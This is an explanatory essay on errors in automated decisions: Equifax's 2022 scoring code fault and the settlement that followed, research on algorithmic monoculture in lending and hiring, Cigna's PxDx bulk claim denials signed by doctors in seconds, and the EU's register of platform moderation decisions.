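Only 1.3% to 3.9% of people active in the credit market disputed anything with the bureaus, according to a CFPB estimate cited in the same handout. If 21% had a correctable mistake in one of their reports, at most about a fifth of them disputed it, even if every dispute was justified.

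### Three weeks of wrong scores

On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on the server that calculated some of its scores. The CFPB concluded that the company had put test code into live use. The code used a fixed date to calculate attributes that depend on the current date, so the scoring models received incorrect figures, although the models themselves worked correctly.

An invented example shows how this could move a score in either direction. Suppose a model counts late payments from the past 24 months, and on 1 April 2022 the server's date is still 1 January. A late payment from February 2020 is 26 months old and should no longer count, but the server calculates its age as 23 months and includes it. A late payment from February 2022 falls after the server's date, so it might not be counted.

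Equifax had fixed the fault by 8 April. The published figures count different things.

| Number | What it counts | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| About 12% | Scores in the period that the fault may have affected | Fannie Mae |
| About 4 million | People for whom Equifax sent a third party a changed score or attribute | Orrick |
| Over 600,000 | People whose score fell by 10 points or more | CFPB |
| Under 300,000 | People whose score moved by 25 points or more | Equifax |
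| 139,000 | People whose score fell by 25 points or more | CFPB |

The first figure comes from *Equifax Coding Error* (2022), a notice from Fannie Mae, one of the two government-sponsored companies that buy most American mortgages. The second is the size of the class in a lawsuit, according to the law firm Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). The figure in Equifax's August 2022 statement doesn't distinguish rises from falls. Compared with the CFPB's 139,000, it suggests that perhaps half of the large shifts were upward, so the error also gave some borrowers better terms than they should have had.

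The effects differed between lenders. One large bank said that 18% of its applicants had wrong scores, which were off by eight points on average, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office. Nydia Jenkins of Florida alleged that her score had dropped by 130 points (National Mortgage Professional, *Class Action Lawsuit Filed Against Equifax Over Glitch*) and said she was paying about $150 more a month for a car loan (Insurance Journal, *Equifax May Face Class-Action Suit After Credit-Score Glitch*, 2022).

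How many people paid more is much less certain. Equifax wrote that only a small number of those with a changed score may have received a different decision, and the CFPB says thousands may have been offered worse terms. If all 600,000 had been applying to lenders with 20-point bands, at least 300,000 would have moved to a worse band. That figure is surely too high, because some lenders use wider bands or give everyone above a certain score the same rate. Mortgage lenders also usually take the middle of the scores from the three bureaus. If the other two scores are 738 and 755, a fall in the Equifax score from 742 to 717 lowers the middle score by only four points, from 742 to 738, though that still crosses a boundary at 740.

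### Four months before the public knew

Equifax stopped the fault far sooner than anyone stopped Robodebt or MiDAS. It isn't clear who first noticed it. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2022) asked the company when it had discovered the problem. In National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), an industry source said that, by Equifax's account, existing controls had contained it.

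The longer delay came after the repair. According to the same source, Equifax first notified lenders around 20 May, six weeks later, and was not notifying consumers. The trade publication broke the story on 27 May. National coverage followed on 2 August, when Equifax posted a statement (Singhal, 2022, *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans*). By then many borrowers would have signed their loans. More than a million people a week had received altered scores or attributes, so even a quick repair left many decisions to revisit.

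Borrowers could not easily have found the fault themselves. It did not affect the information in credit reports, as Equifax has repeatedly said to reassure people, so someone who checked their report would have found no error to dispute. Equifax advised people who thought the fault had affected a decision to ask their lender, which mainly helped those who already had a reason to suspect it.

The mortgage companies treated the problem differently from an ordinary file error. Fannie Mae decided that the underlying mistakes were not "material erroneous credit data errors" under its rules and wrote separate requirements for the affected loans, according to Orrick's *Fannie and Freddie release updated guidance on credit score coding glitch* (2022).

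### What the CFPB ordered, and what people may receive

The January 2025 order addresses both the scores and the disputes. Equifax must review any system change likely to materially affect files or reports, and monitor the results afterwards. It may no longer adopt a furnisher's answer to a dispute without evaluating it. It must define which answers are illogical and resolve them, look at earlier disputes about the same item before rejecting a repeat, and show people the entry before and after the dispute. It must also track how often each furnisher gives illogical answers, attracts repeat disputes and insists that its data are correct, and identify furnishers whose data it should remove. This tracking could reveal a collector that has misfiled a thousand debts. Equifax had a year to test a new online dispute system with consumers and another 120 days to provide it, which made it due around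 May 2026.

The order does not require Equifax to introduce new code gradually. If Equifax had sent 1% of requests to the new code for the first three weeks, the fault would have reached about 40,000 people instead of four million. Comparing the old and new code on the same files before launch could have revealed the fault without affecting anyone.

Equifax paid a $15 million penalty, but the order did not require it to compensate the people with wrong scores. The company offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that corrected their customers' prices, and "dozens" accepted, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. This was sensible because a lender can recalculate a rate without the customer doing anything, but it depended on the lender choosing to take part. New York separately obtained $725,000 over about 76,000 lowered scores,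 less than $10 per score.

Borrowers who sued Equifax also asked the court to make the company tell each affected person what it had got wrong and to whom it had sent the error. In 2023 Judge Leigh Martin May refused, reasoning that Congress had not given private litigants a general power to obtain such orders under the credit-reporting law. The judge did let the main claim for damages proceed (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*). The ruling left changes to the company's procedures mainly to regulators, and the CFPB now has less capacity for such work.

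In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million, while denying liability. Lawyers for the borrowers call it by far the largest class settlement under the credit-reporting law, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). That is $25 for each of the four million borrowers, before lawyers' fees and other costs. What remains will be split equally among those who file a claim within 90 days of the notice. If fees and costs took a third of the money and 10% of the class claimed, each claimant would get about $167. A final hearing is due on 22 January 2027, according to *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* by Gibbs Mura, one of the firms representing the class.

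The equal shares are hard to defend. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) includes in the class anyone whose reported score or attribute differed from the correct one, including people whose scores went up. They would receive as much as someone in Jenkins's position, who says she lost $150 a month. Equifax had recalculated the scores in 2022 to assess the damage, and the settlement uses this analysis to define the class. Payments could have been based on the points each person lost, with a separate process for people who could prove a larger loss. Anyone who neither claims nor opts out gets nothing and gives up their right to sue over the fault.

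### Losing the second chance

A borrower refused by one lender can normally try another. Suppose a million people who deserve a loan each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given person is 0.05⁵, or about 0.3 in a million. If the mistakes all come from the same faulty records, all five lenders refuse the same 50,000 people.

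| Among one million deserving applicants | Independent errors | One shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Total wrongful refusals | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| People refused at least once | about 226,000 | 50,000 |
| People refused by all five | about 0.3 | 50,000 |

Each lender has the same error rate in both columns, so an audit of one lender at a time would find no difference.

Real lenders fall between these two cases. They write their own rules, and some errors appear in only one bureau's file. But even a little sharing undoes the protection that independent errors provide. If a tenth of the 5% came from a shared record, about 5,000 people in a million would still be refused by every lender, about 16,000 times as many as with independent errors.

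### Tests of shared models

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even if the system is accurate overall. Inaccurate systems will all fail some of the same people by chance, so *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) divides the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the errors were independent. A ratio above 1 means the systems fail the same people more often than chance would explain.

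Toups and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to commercial systems that classify images, speech and text. All the systems misclassified some of the same people, and improvements in one system mostly helped people whom another already classified correctly. The study didn't examine lending, but its results suggest that better accuracy at each firm may not help people whom every firm rejects.

The largest test on real applicants comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a learned model for each position compared their play with that of current employees. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers typically rejected these without human review.

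Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by the models for all four. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, chance alone would give about 3% (0.418⁴). Among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected for all ten, against about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rate, was also well below the observed figures. Some employers shared an identical model, but this affected few people and does not explain most of the excess. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so different models kept assessing the same results, much as different lenders assess the same credit file.

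The excess does not show that the rejections were wrong, because someone who would do badly in most of these jobs ought to be turned down more often than chance predicts. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and found that about as many applicants were rejected everywhere as would be if the firms decided independently. This is weaker support than it appears, because the experimenters designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in merit that would lead several employers to reject the same person.

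The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 models. None was rejected by all of them, and the least successful got 52 recommendations. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. When the simulation limited them to positions that similar applicants had tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

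*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies how to train several models so that they seldom all fail the same person, and gives loan approvals at different banks as an example. In one setting, it finds that rerunning the same algorithm on the same data helps little, and that the models need more data. Credit scoring has a similar problem, because a debt wrongly listed in an applicant's file would distort the results of five different models that all use the file.

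### When shared decisions do no extra harm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not the employers share an algorithm. With three candidates, two employers and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out either way. Even when employers share an algorithm, a candidate rejected by one may still be hired by another, because the runner-up for the first job may be first in line for the next.

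This is convincing for jobs, but Hedden and Raghavan mention an exception that matters more for loans. If every firm accepts anyone above a fixed score, separate algorithms do let more people through than a shared one. They reply that, in hiring, this would mean assuming there are more jobs. Lenders have limited funds too, but they don't usually have a fixed number of loans, and they generally welcome another creditworthy customer. A wrong record can therefore keep someone from getting a loan without anyone else getting it instead.

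Being able to apply to several lenders also helps people who can't repay get loans. If five lenders each wrongly approve 5% of such applicants, and their mistakes are independent, about 23% of those who apply to all five will be approved by at least one. Sharing accurate records between lenders prevents some of these loans, which can harm both borrower and lender.

Automated scoring has probably also widened access to credit. A lender can assess a stranger in another state at low cost, where a branch manager might have relied on acquaintance or prejudice. In a 2007 report to Congress, the Federal Reserve said the savings in time and cost were generally believed to have increased access to credit. That judgement applies to lending as a whole, and wider access does little for someone whose file is wrong. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect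 and remove, because the outcomes depend directly on its rankings. Equifax's recalculation partly supports this, since it identified millions of affected people in one analysis.

### Two European rulings on scores

In the EU, the rules on automated decisions can now apply to the firm that calculates a credit score. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, to give her information about her score and delete entries she said were wrong. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is an automated decision under data-protection law if a lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise the agency could have said that it only supplied a number, and the lender could not have explained how that number was calculated. Such decisions are lawful only under certain conditions, and people can generally contest them and ask for a person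 to intervene.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. The firm could not meet this requirement just by handing over a formula, though it might do so by showing how different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

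An explanation of this kind could have revealed the Equifax error, which credit reports did not show. A borrower told that the model had counted one late payment in the past 24 months could have checked the date and seen that the payment was older than that. But the borrower would have had to ask for the explanation, and few people do that when their loan is approved.

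## Cigna's bulk denials: human approval at 1.2 seconds a claim

At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, a company doctor signed each denial on medical grounds, so customers already had the human involvement that EU rules let people ask for. In March 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that these doctors had refused more than 300,000 payments in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records. They refused roughly 35,000 payments a week, nearly seven times the number of suspensions that HMRC's staff began in their busiest week.

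### Two codes and a list

A medical bill carries a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis. For certain procedures, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses it accepts as good reasons to do them. Its software compares each bill with the list in a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which uses a fixed rule rather than a learned model. If the codes match, the software pays the claim. If they don't, it puts the claim into a batch for denial, and a medical director (a doctor Cigna employs to review claims) signs the whole batch electronically.

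Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors saw no patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain in 2021. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was "not medically necessary". Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. He then asked for an outside review. In June 2022, seven months after the test, an independent doctor found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

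A list of accepted diagnoses works badly for tests like this one, because the doctor orders the test to make a diagnosis. Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for a vitamin D test, some of which may be symptoms, but the code on van Terheyden's bill evidently wasn't on the list.

### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

The total time the doctors spent is easy to work out:

300,000 denials × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

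At 1.2 seconds each, one person could sign 300,000 denials in two and a half working weeks. One medical director signed about 60,000 in a single month and 121,000 in two. That doctor and two colleagues signed at least 264,000, close to nine-tenths of the total if the total was not much above 300,000.

Most people can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. A doctor might notice that a batch was far larger than usual or included a procedure that didn't belong on the list. But the doctor had no time to open a file, read the notes or check whether a clerk had typed the wrong code.

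More time alone would not have helped much, because the list already determines what the codes mean. A doctor who looked at the same two codes for an hour would have reached the same answer as the software. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received did not even include the patient's race and gender.

Suppose 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrongful, and the doctors had spent five minutes on each of one in every hundred files and caught 80% of the errors. That would have taken 250 hours and helped 240 of the 30,000 wrongly denied patients. Reviewing every file would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 72 full-time doctors over the two months. The smaller check would still have been worth doing, because whoever maintained the list could have checked which codes the 240 errors shared and corrected the list for everyone.

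### Why Cigna stopped paying without looking

Before PxDx, a denial on medical grounds went through a nurse and then a medical director, and former executives said processing it could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying for a cheap test made more sense than denying it. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team developed PxDx, said insurers don't want to spend more on a review than the claim is worth.

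In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve damage test without review, and it considered adding the test to the list. Officials estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had cost even $200 to process the old way, the denials would have cost about $3.6 million, more than they saved. The cost of review had therefore acted as an unplanned limit on denials, much as staff costs had limited Australia's debt investigations before Robodebt. Cigna added the test even though it acknowledged in a presentation that the change would "create a negative customer experience".

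The old practice was also flawed. If nobody looks at a claim, a pointless test can go unnoticed, and employers and patients pay for it through their premiums. Muney argues that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care, and some of the 17,800 tests were surely unneeded.

But Cigna could have chosen a review that took more than a click and cost less than hundreds of dollars. Five minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour costs $12.50, which is worth spending on a $350 bill if there is a reasonable chance the denial is wrong.

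### Cigna's reply

Cigna said in a published response that PxDx is a simple way to pay doctors faster for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims checked, the software checked about 5 million in two months, which is plausible for a company that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. But the figures don't help establish what share of the denials were wrongful, because a system can pay 94% of claims correctly and still wrongly deny most of the rest.

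Cigna also stresses that nobody loses treatment, since the check happens afterwards. That is true, and it makes PxDx less dangerous than a refusal to approve an operation. The company adds that most patients pay nothing extra, because a provider in its network should not bill them for a claim that PxDx has refused, so the clinic takes the loss. But van Terheyden did get a bill, and Cigna's own presentation on the nerve test mentioned a "potential for increased out of pocket costs". Neither side has published how many patients paid.

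Cigna also argues that the doctor's office can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code and have it paid automatically. This is convenient for the office, but it also suggests that many of the denials were unnecessary. Cigna could use the software to request a better code before refusing a claim, as HMRC now writes to families before it stops their benefit.

The two sides disagree most about what kind of decision PxDx makes. Cigna compares it to the public Medicare programme, which also turns down bills without an appropriate diagnosis code. ProPublica replies that Medicare's automatic system rejects claims for wrong coding but not on medical grounds. Van Terheyden's letter gave a medical ground, and in its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. A clerk or a computer can check a code, but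 many states require a doctor to review a denial on medical grounds. If PxDx were only a coding check, it would not need a doctor's signature, and Cigna could tell patients to ask their doctor for a different code.

Cigna told InsuranceNewsNet that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm" (*Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*). Cigna is right about AI, but a program that checks codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, though the label is not important.

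RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* calls van Terheyden's case a poor example for ProPublica to use, but expresses "little doubt" that Cigna and every other insurer deny claims they should pay.

### Where the 80% figure came from

The figure often mentioned in accounts of PxDx, that about 80% of appealed denials were overturned, describes a different group of decisions. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), an article about the PxDx lawsuit, gives it for denials that "were appealed by Cigna customers".

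The source is a letter to Cigna from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who then chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. ProPublica reported in a follow-up article that the letter was about refusals by Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans to approve treatment in advance. Patients appealed about one in five of those refusals and won about 80% of the time. Rodgers wrote that *if* the figures were at all illustrative of Cigna's other business, PxDx would be leading people to pay for care their insurance should cover.

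PxDx denials may have a very different reversal rate. They concern cheaper services and come after treatment, and a doctor's office can correct a denial without an appeal by resubmitting the claim with a new code.

Even if 80% of PxDx appeals succeeded, the share of denials that were wrongful would remain very uncertain, because Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal. If appeals were decided correctly, anywhere from 12,000 to 297,000 of the 300,000 denials (4% to 99%) could be wrongful.

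The patients' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) uses a lower appeal rate. It alleges that Cigna knows only about 0.2% of policyholders will appeal. A similar complaint, *Veinbergs v. Cigna Corporation et al*, cites a KFF study for this number, apparently one from its series on HealthCare.gov plans, so the 0.2% seems to come from another group of patients too. Cigna's own estimate is 25 times higher and is the better guide to PxDx, although it is a forecast, not a count.

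If 5% of the 300,000 denials were appealed, about 285,000 would go unchallenged. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, described the temptation from an insurer's point of view: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

### The California lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd decided which of their claims could go ahead, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judges generally assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim.

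The plaintiffs' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Drozd held that the plan's plain language does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The patients could therefore pursue a claim that Cigna breached its duty to them under the federal law on employers' benefit plans.

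California law also allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision. Cigna argued that federal law overrode the state's rule. Drozd rejected this argument partly because the rule limits what insurers can sell. Under it, Californians may not buy a cheaper policy that lets someone or something other than a clinician decide what is medically necessary.

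All six plaintiffs lost their claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the terms in their plans that entitled them to the money. The judge let them try again, but Cigna answered the existing complaint in May 2025. The plaintiffs also had not asked for reprocessing, an order to decide claims again under the right standard. That remedy is the closest to HMRC's recheck of every open case. A victory might therefore change how Cigna handles claims without automatically getting anyone's old bills paid.

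Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, could not challenge PxDx because Cigna had apparently not used it to decide their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter giving the codes and the coverage policy, and that no such letters existed for these three. They had no evidence to the contrary. Patients can rarely tell which of an insurer's systems produced a denial, and these three seem to have guessed wrong.

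According to the complaint, Randall Rentsch received a denial letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but he says he learned what PxDx was only from ProPublica's article. Drozd ruled that his state-law claim was too late because of the letter. His federal claim survived because it depended on what he actually knew. Cigna has since denied sending him the letter.

Abdulhussein Abbas left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). That leaves Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, and under the 2025 ruling only Dababneh can pursue the state claim. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' arguments for a class action and March 2027 for the last reply. A similar class action in Connecticut uses the same documents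 and witnesses. The California trial is set for 30 November 2027, more than five and a half years after the denials in ProPublica's records.

The court could rule either way on class certification. PxDx treated every mismatch alike, and similar uniform treatment helped the Bank of America cardholders seek certification. But some of the refused tests were probably unnecessary, and the court may need to look at individual files to identify them.

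### Prediction tools and the laws on clinicians

*The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) lists the Cigna case with suits against two other insurers, UnitedHealth in Minnesota and Humana in Kentucky, over tools that make predictions about patients. The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that the company used a flawed AI program to deny care to older people in its Medicare Advantage plans (Payerchin, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, November 2023). The suit could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

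If the allegations are correct, these tools could do more harm per decision than PxDx, because a patient may go without care instead of receiving a bill for it. Their errors would also be harder to demonstrate. Anyone with Cigna's list can see whether it leaves out bone pain as a reason for a vitamin D test. A wrong prediction about one patient proves little, since even a good model makes some. (UnitedHealth may have had something like PxDx as well. Muney says his group built a similar system there, and the company did not directly answer ProPublica's question about it.)

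Maryland, like California, expects doctors to do more than sign. It requires insurers' doctors to evaluate each case under group health plans objectively and flexibly. Its insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply. Yet Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade before regulators publicly showed interest. One former executive said that colleagues had worried it "might fall into a legal gray zone", and that Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

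The signatures may have helped hide the process. A letter signed by a doctor looks like one doctor's opinion about one patient, so a regulator who receives a complaint has little reason to suspect that the claim was denied in bulk. After the article, Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, said he and other regulators were rechecking their complaint records for signs of automatic denials.

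Regulators could find such systems sooner by asking insurers how many denials each reviewer signs and how long the reviews take. Cigna could report this with almost no extra work, because it already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

### What a reviewer needs

A required signature can stop a wrongful denial only if the doctor has the relevant facts, has time to read them and can disagree without being punished. Debby Day, a medical director who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years, had the relevant facts. She told Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, that she kept finding mistakes in the case files nurses prepared for her, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the file and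 prevented what would almost certainly have been a denial.

By her account, Cigna tracked the time she took, placed her on a performance plan and warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job if she did not work faster. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she said. Cigna says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Even if Cigna does not pay them to do so, a speed target has a similar effect if accepting a denial takes a click and questioning it takes ten minutes.

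Even a doctor who consults the patient's records can get the answer wrong, as the one who rejected van Terheyden's first appeal did.

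## The EU's public register of content removals and account bans

After the article about Cigna, insurance regulators had to search old complaints for signs of bulk denials. The European Union has tried to make online platforms' decisions countable from the start. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms to record in a public database each restriction they place on a user's post, product listing or account. In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion decisions from the previous 180 days, or about 148 million a week. The records don't show whether the decisions were wrongful.

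### One account, four stages

A platform that restricts a user must first send a *statement of reasons* explaining what the platform did, which rule it applied and whether it used automation. In May 2026 Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, found that he had lost two Instagram accounts, one for a podcast and one for a business renting equipment to artists. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had already taken down the linked Facebook account. Meta's email gave no specific reason, and the company had never objected to his content before. Meta says its explanations comply with the Act.

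The platform must also send the statement, without personal details, to the public database. Soza Martínez could look there for Instagram suspensions on the right date, but he couldn't tell which record was his. A researcher also couldn't tell from the records that one person had lost three accounts.

At the third stage, users can complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. When Soza Martínez followed a link to file an objection, he read that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not sent any. Ann Austin, who runs an artists' platform in Hamburg, paid for a Meta subscription that promises access to human support. She reached one person, who couldn't help, and Meta later disabled her account permanently. Meta announced in March 2026 that people would still play a central role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals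 against account bans. It did not answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether a person reviews every such appeal.

In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta's complaint form did not let users explain their case or attach evidence, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Meta has now promised to add a text box and room for three files (Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 the Commission made the promise binding and gave Meta four months to carry it out (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*), but the commitments don't specify who will read the files.

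Finally, the user can go to an independent dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe, which is free for users, has the largest caseload with published details. It asks the platform for the post that led to the suspension and checks it against the platform's own rules. In one case, TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. The centre found that the post did not break the rule, and TikTok accepted the decision. Platforms must engage with dispute bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

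This stage would probably help someone in Soza Martínez's position less. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions in the year to March 2026, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them (*Transparency Report*, 2026). If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default, but the user may still not get the account back.

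### The latest totals

The figures below come from the Commission's database, the dispute centre and two analyses of the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined eight social media platforms' records in the database. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the complaints and disputes reported by platforms with more than 45 million EU users.

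| What it counts | Platforms | Period | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions | 367 platforms | 180 days to early September 2026 | 3.8 billion | 43% marked fully automated |
| Recorded decisions | Facebook and Instagram | July–December 2025 | 237 million | None marked fully automated |
| Complaints decided | Largest platforms that disclosed outcomes | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% fully or partly reversed |
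| Outside disputes decided | Largest platforms | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% against the platform |
| Outside disputes decided | Platforms covered by Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025–March 2026 | about 10,300 | 17% overturned and 12% upheld after review, 72% decided by default |

Most of the 3.8 billion decisions have little to do with accounts. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to Maynard. At Meta, though, more than three-quarters of the records concern accounts, or at least 178 million in six months. Many of these accounts were probably fake, and some of the restrictions may have been milder than a ban, so this figure is not the number of people who lost an account.

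The platforms' reports give a much smaller figure of 827,144 suspensions for repeatedly posting clearly illegal content. Amazon, Pornhub and AliExpress account for over 99% of them. The figure excludes bans for breaking a platform's own terms, which is the usual reason for a ban at Meta.

Since the Act took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the second half of 2025, the reversal rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing seller SHEIN. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate", but it covers only decisions that somebody challenged. Facebook and Instagram decided about 15.3 million complaints and reversed roughly 36% of the decisions challenged. There were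 237 million recorded decisions, most of them never challenged, so the share that were wrong could be anywhere from 2% to 96%, even if Meta judged every complaint correctly. Comparing complaints with recorded decisions is also imprecise, because some complaints come from people who wanted Meta to remove someone else's post.

The 85.5% figure for outside disputes probably overstates how often platforms were wrong. At Appeals Centre Europe, users won 88% of all decisions if defaults count as wins, but 59% of those where staff saw the content. Users won 35% of the reviewed cases about suspended accounts, of which there were fewer than 150. Outside disputes are also very rare. Users of the largest platforms filed 14,989 in six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints decided.

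### What the records leave out

Platforms classify their own decisions, and they don't use the same definitions. TikTok marked 91% of its records as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta's separate reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, even though it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. The official figure of 43% fully automated therefore combines records classified under different definitions.

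Some decisions never reach the database. X reported taking about 20.9 million actions on its own initiative under its terms in the second half of 2025, but Trujillo and colleagues found no matching records. For YouTube's user content, the database listed about 170,000 such actions, while the company reported nearly 30 million. Other records arrive late. Half of X's records took more than 30 days to arrive, and TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the period.

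The reasons are also vague. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) estimate that more than 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms rather than a law. Each statement must use one of 17 categories, including a catch-all for other violations of the terms. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the catch-all has its own subcategories for nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories such as the protection of minors. Anything a platform's terms prohibit is also a violation of those terms, so a platform can choose the catch-all without saying anything false. Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model to sort platforms' terms into the categories and found heavy overlap, but the overlap in the official list is better evidence because the model often disagreed with their human annotator.

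The database has no field showing whether the user complained or whether the platform reversed its decision, so nobody could use it to find the wrong decisions. Platforms publish accuracy figures for their automated systems. Facebook reports 100%, apparently after rounding, but this means little when violations are rare. More usefully, it reports that 96% of the items its systems identify as violations really are violations. If 4% of Facebook's 184 million recorded decisions were wrong, that would be about 7.4 million errors in six months, or some 280,000 a week.

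### Testing the register on the 2025 bans

In early June 2025, Instagram users in many countries began reporting sudden bans, some for supposedly sharing child abuse material. TechCentral.ie's *Instagram users complain of massive bans* covered the complaints on 18 June. Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups that month but denied a wider one. The Annapurna Express's *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans* reported that more than 36,000 people had signed a petition by August. Meta overturned some bans after journalists raised them with the company. It is unclear how many of the others were wrongful, or whether they had a common cause.

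Meta's half-yearly reports came too late to serve as a warning. The *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which covers January to June, is dated 29 August, about twelve weeks after the complaints began. Meta filed records in the database almost every day in the second half of 2025, so anyone monitoring it might have seen a jump in account bans within days or weeks.

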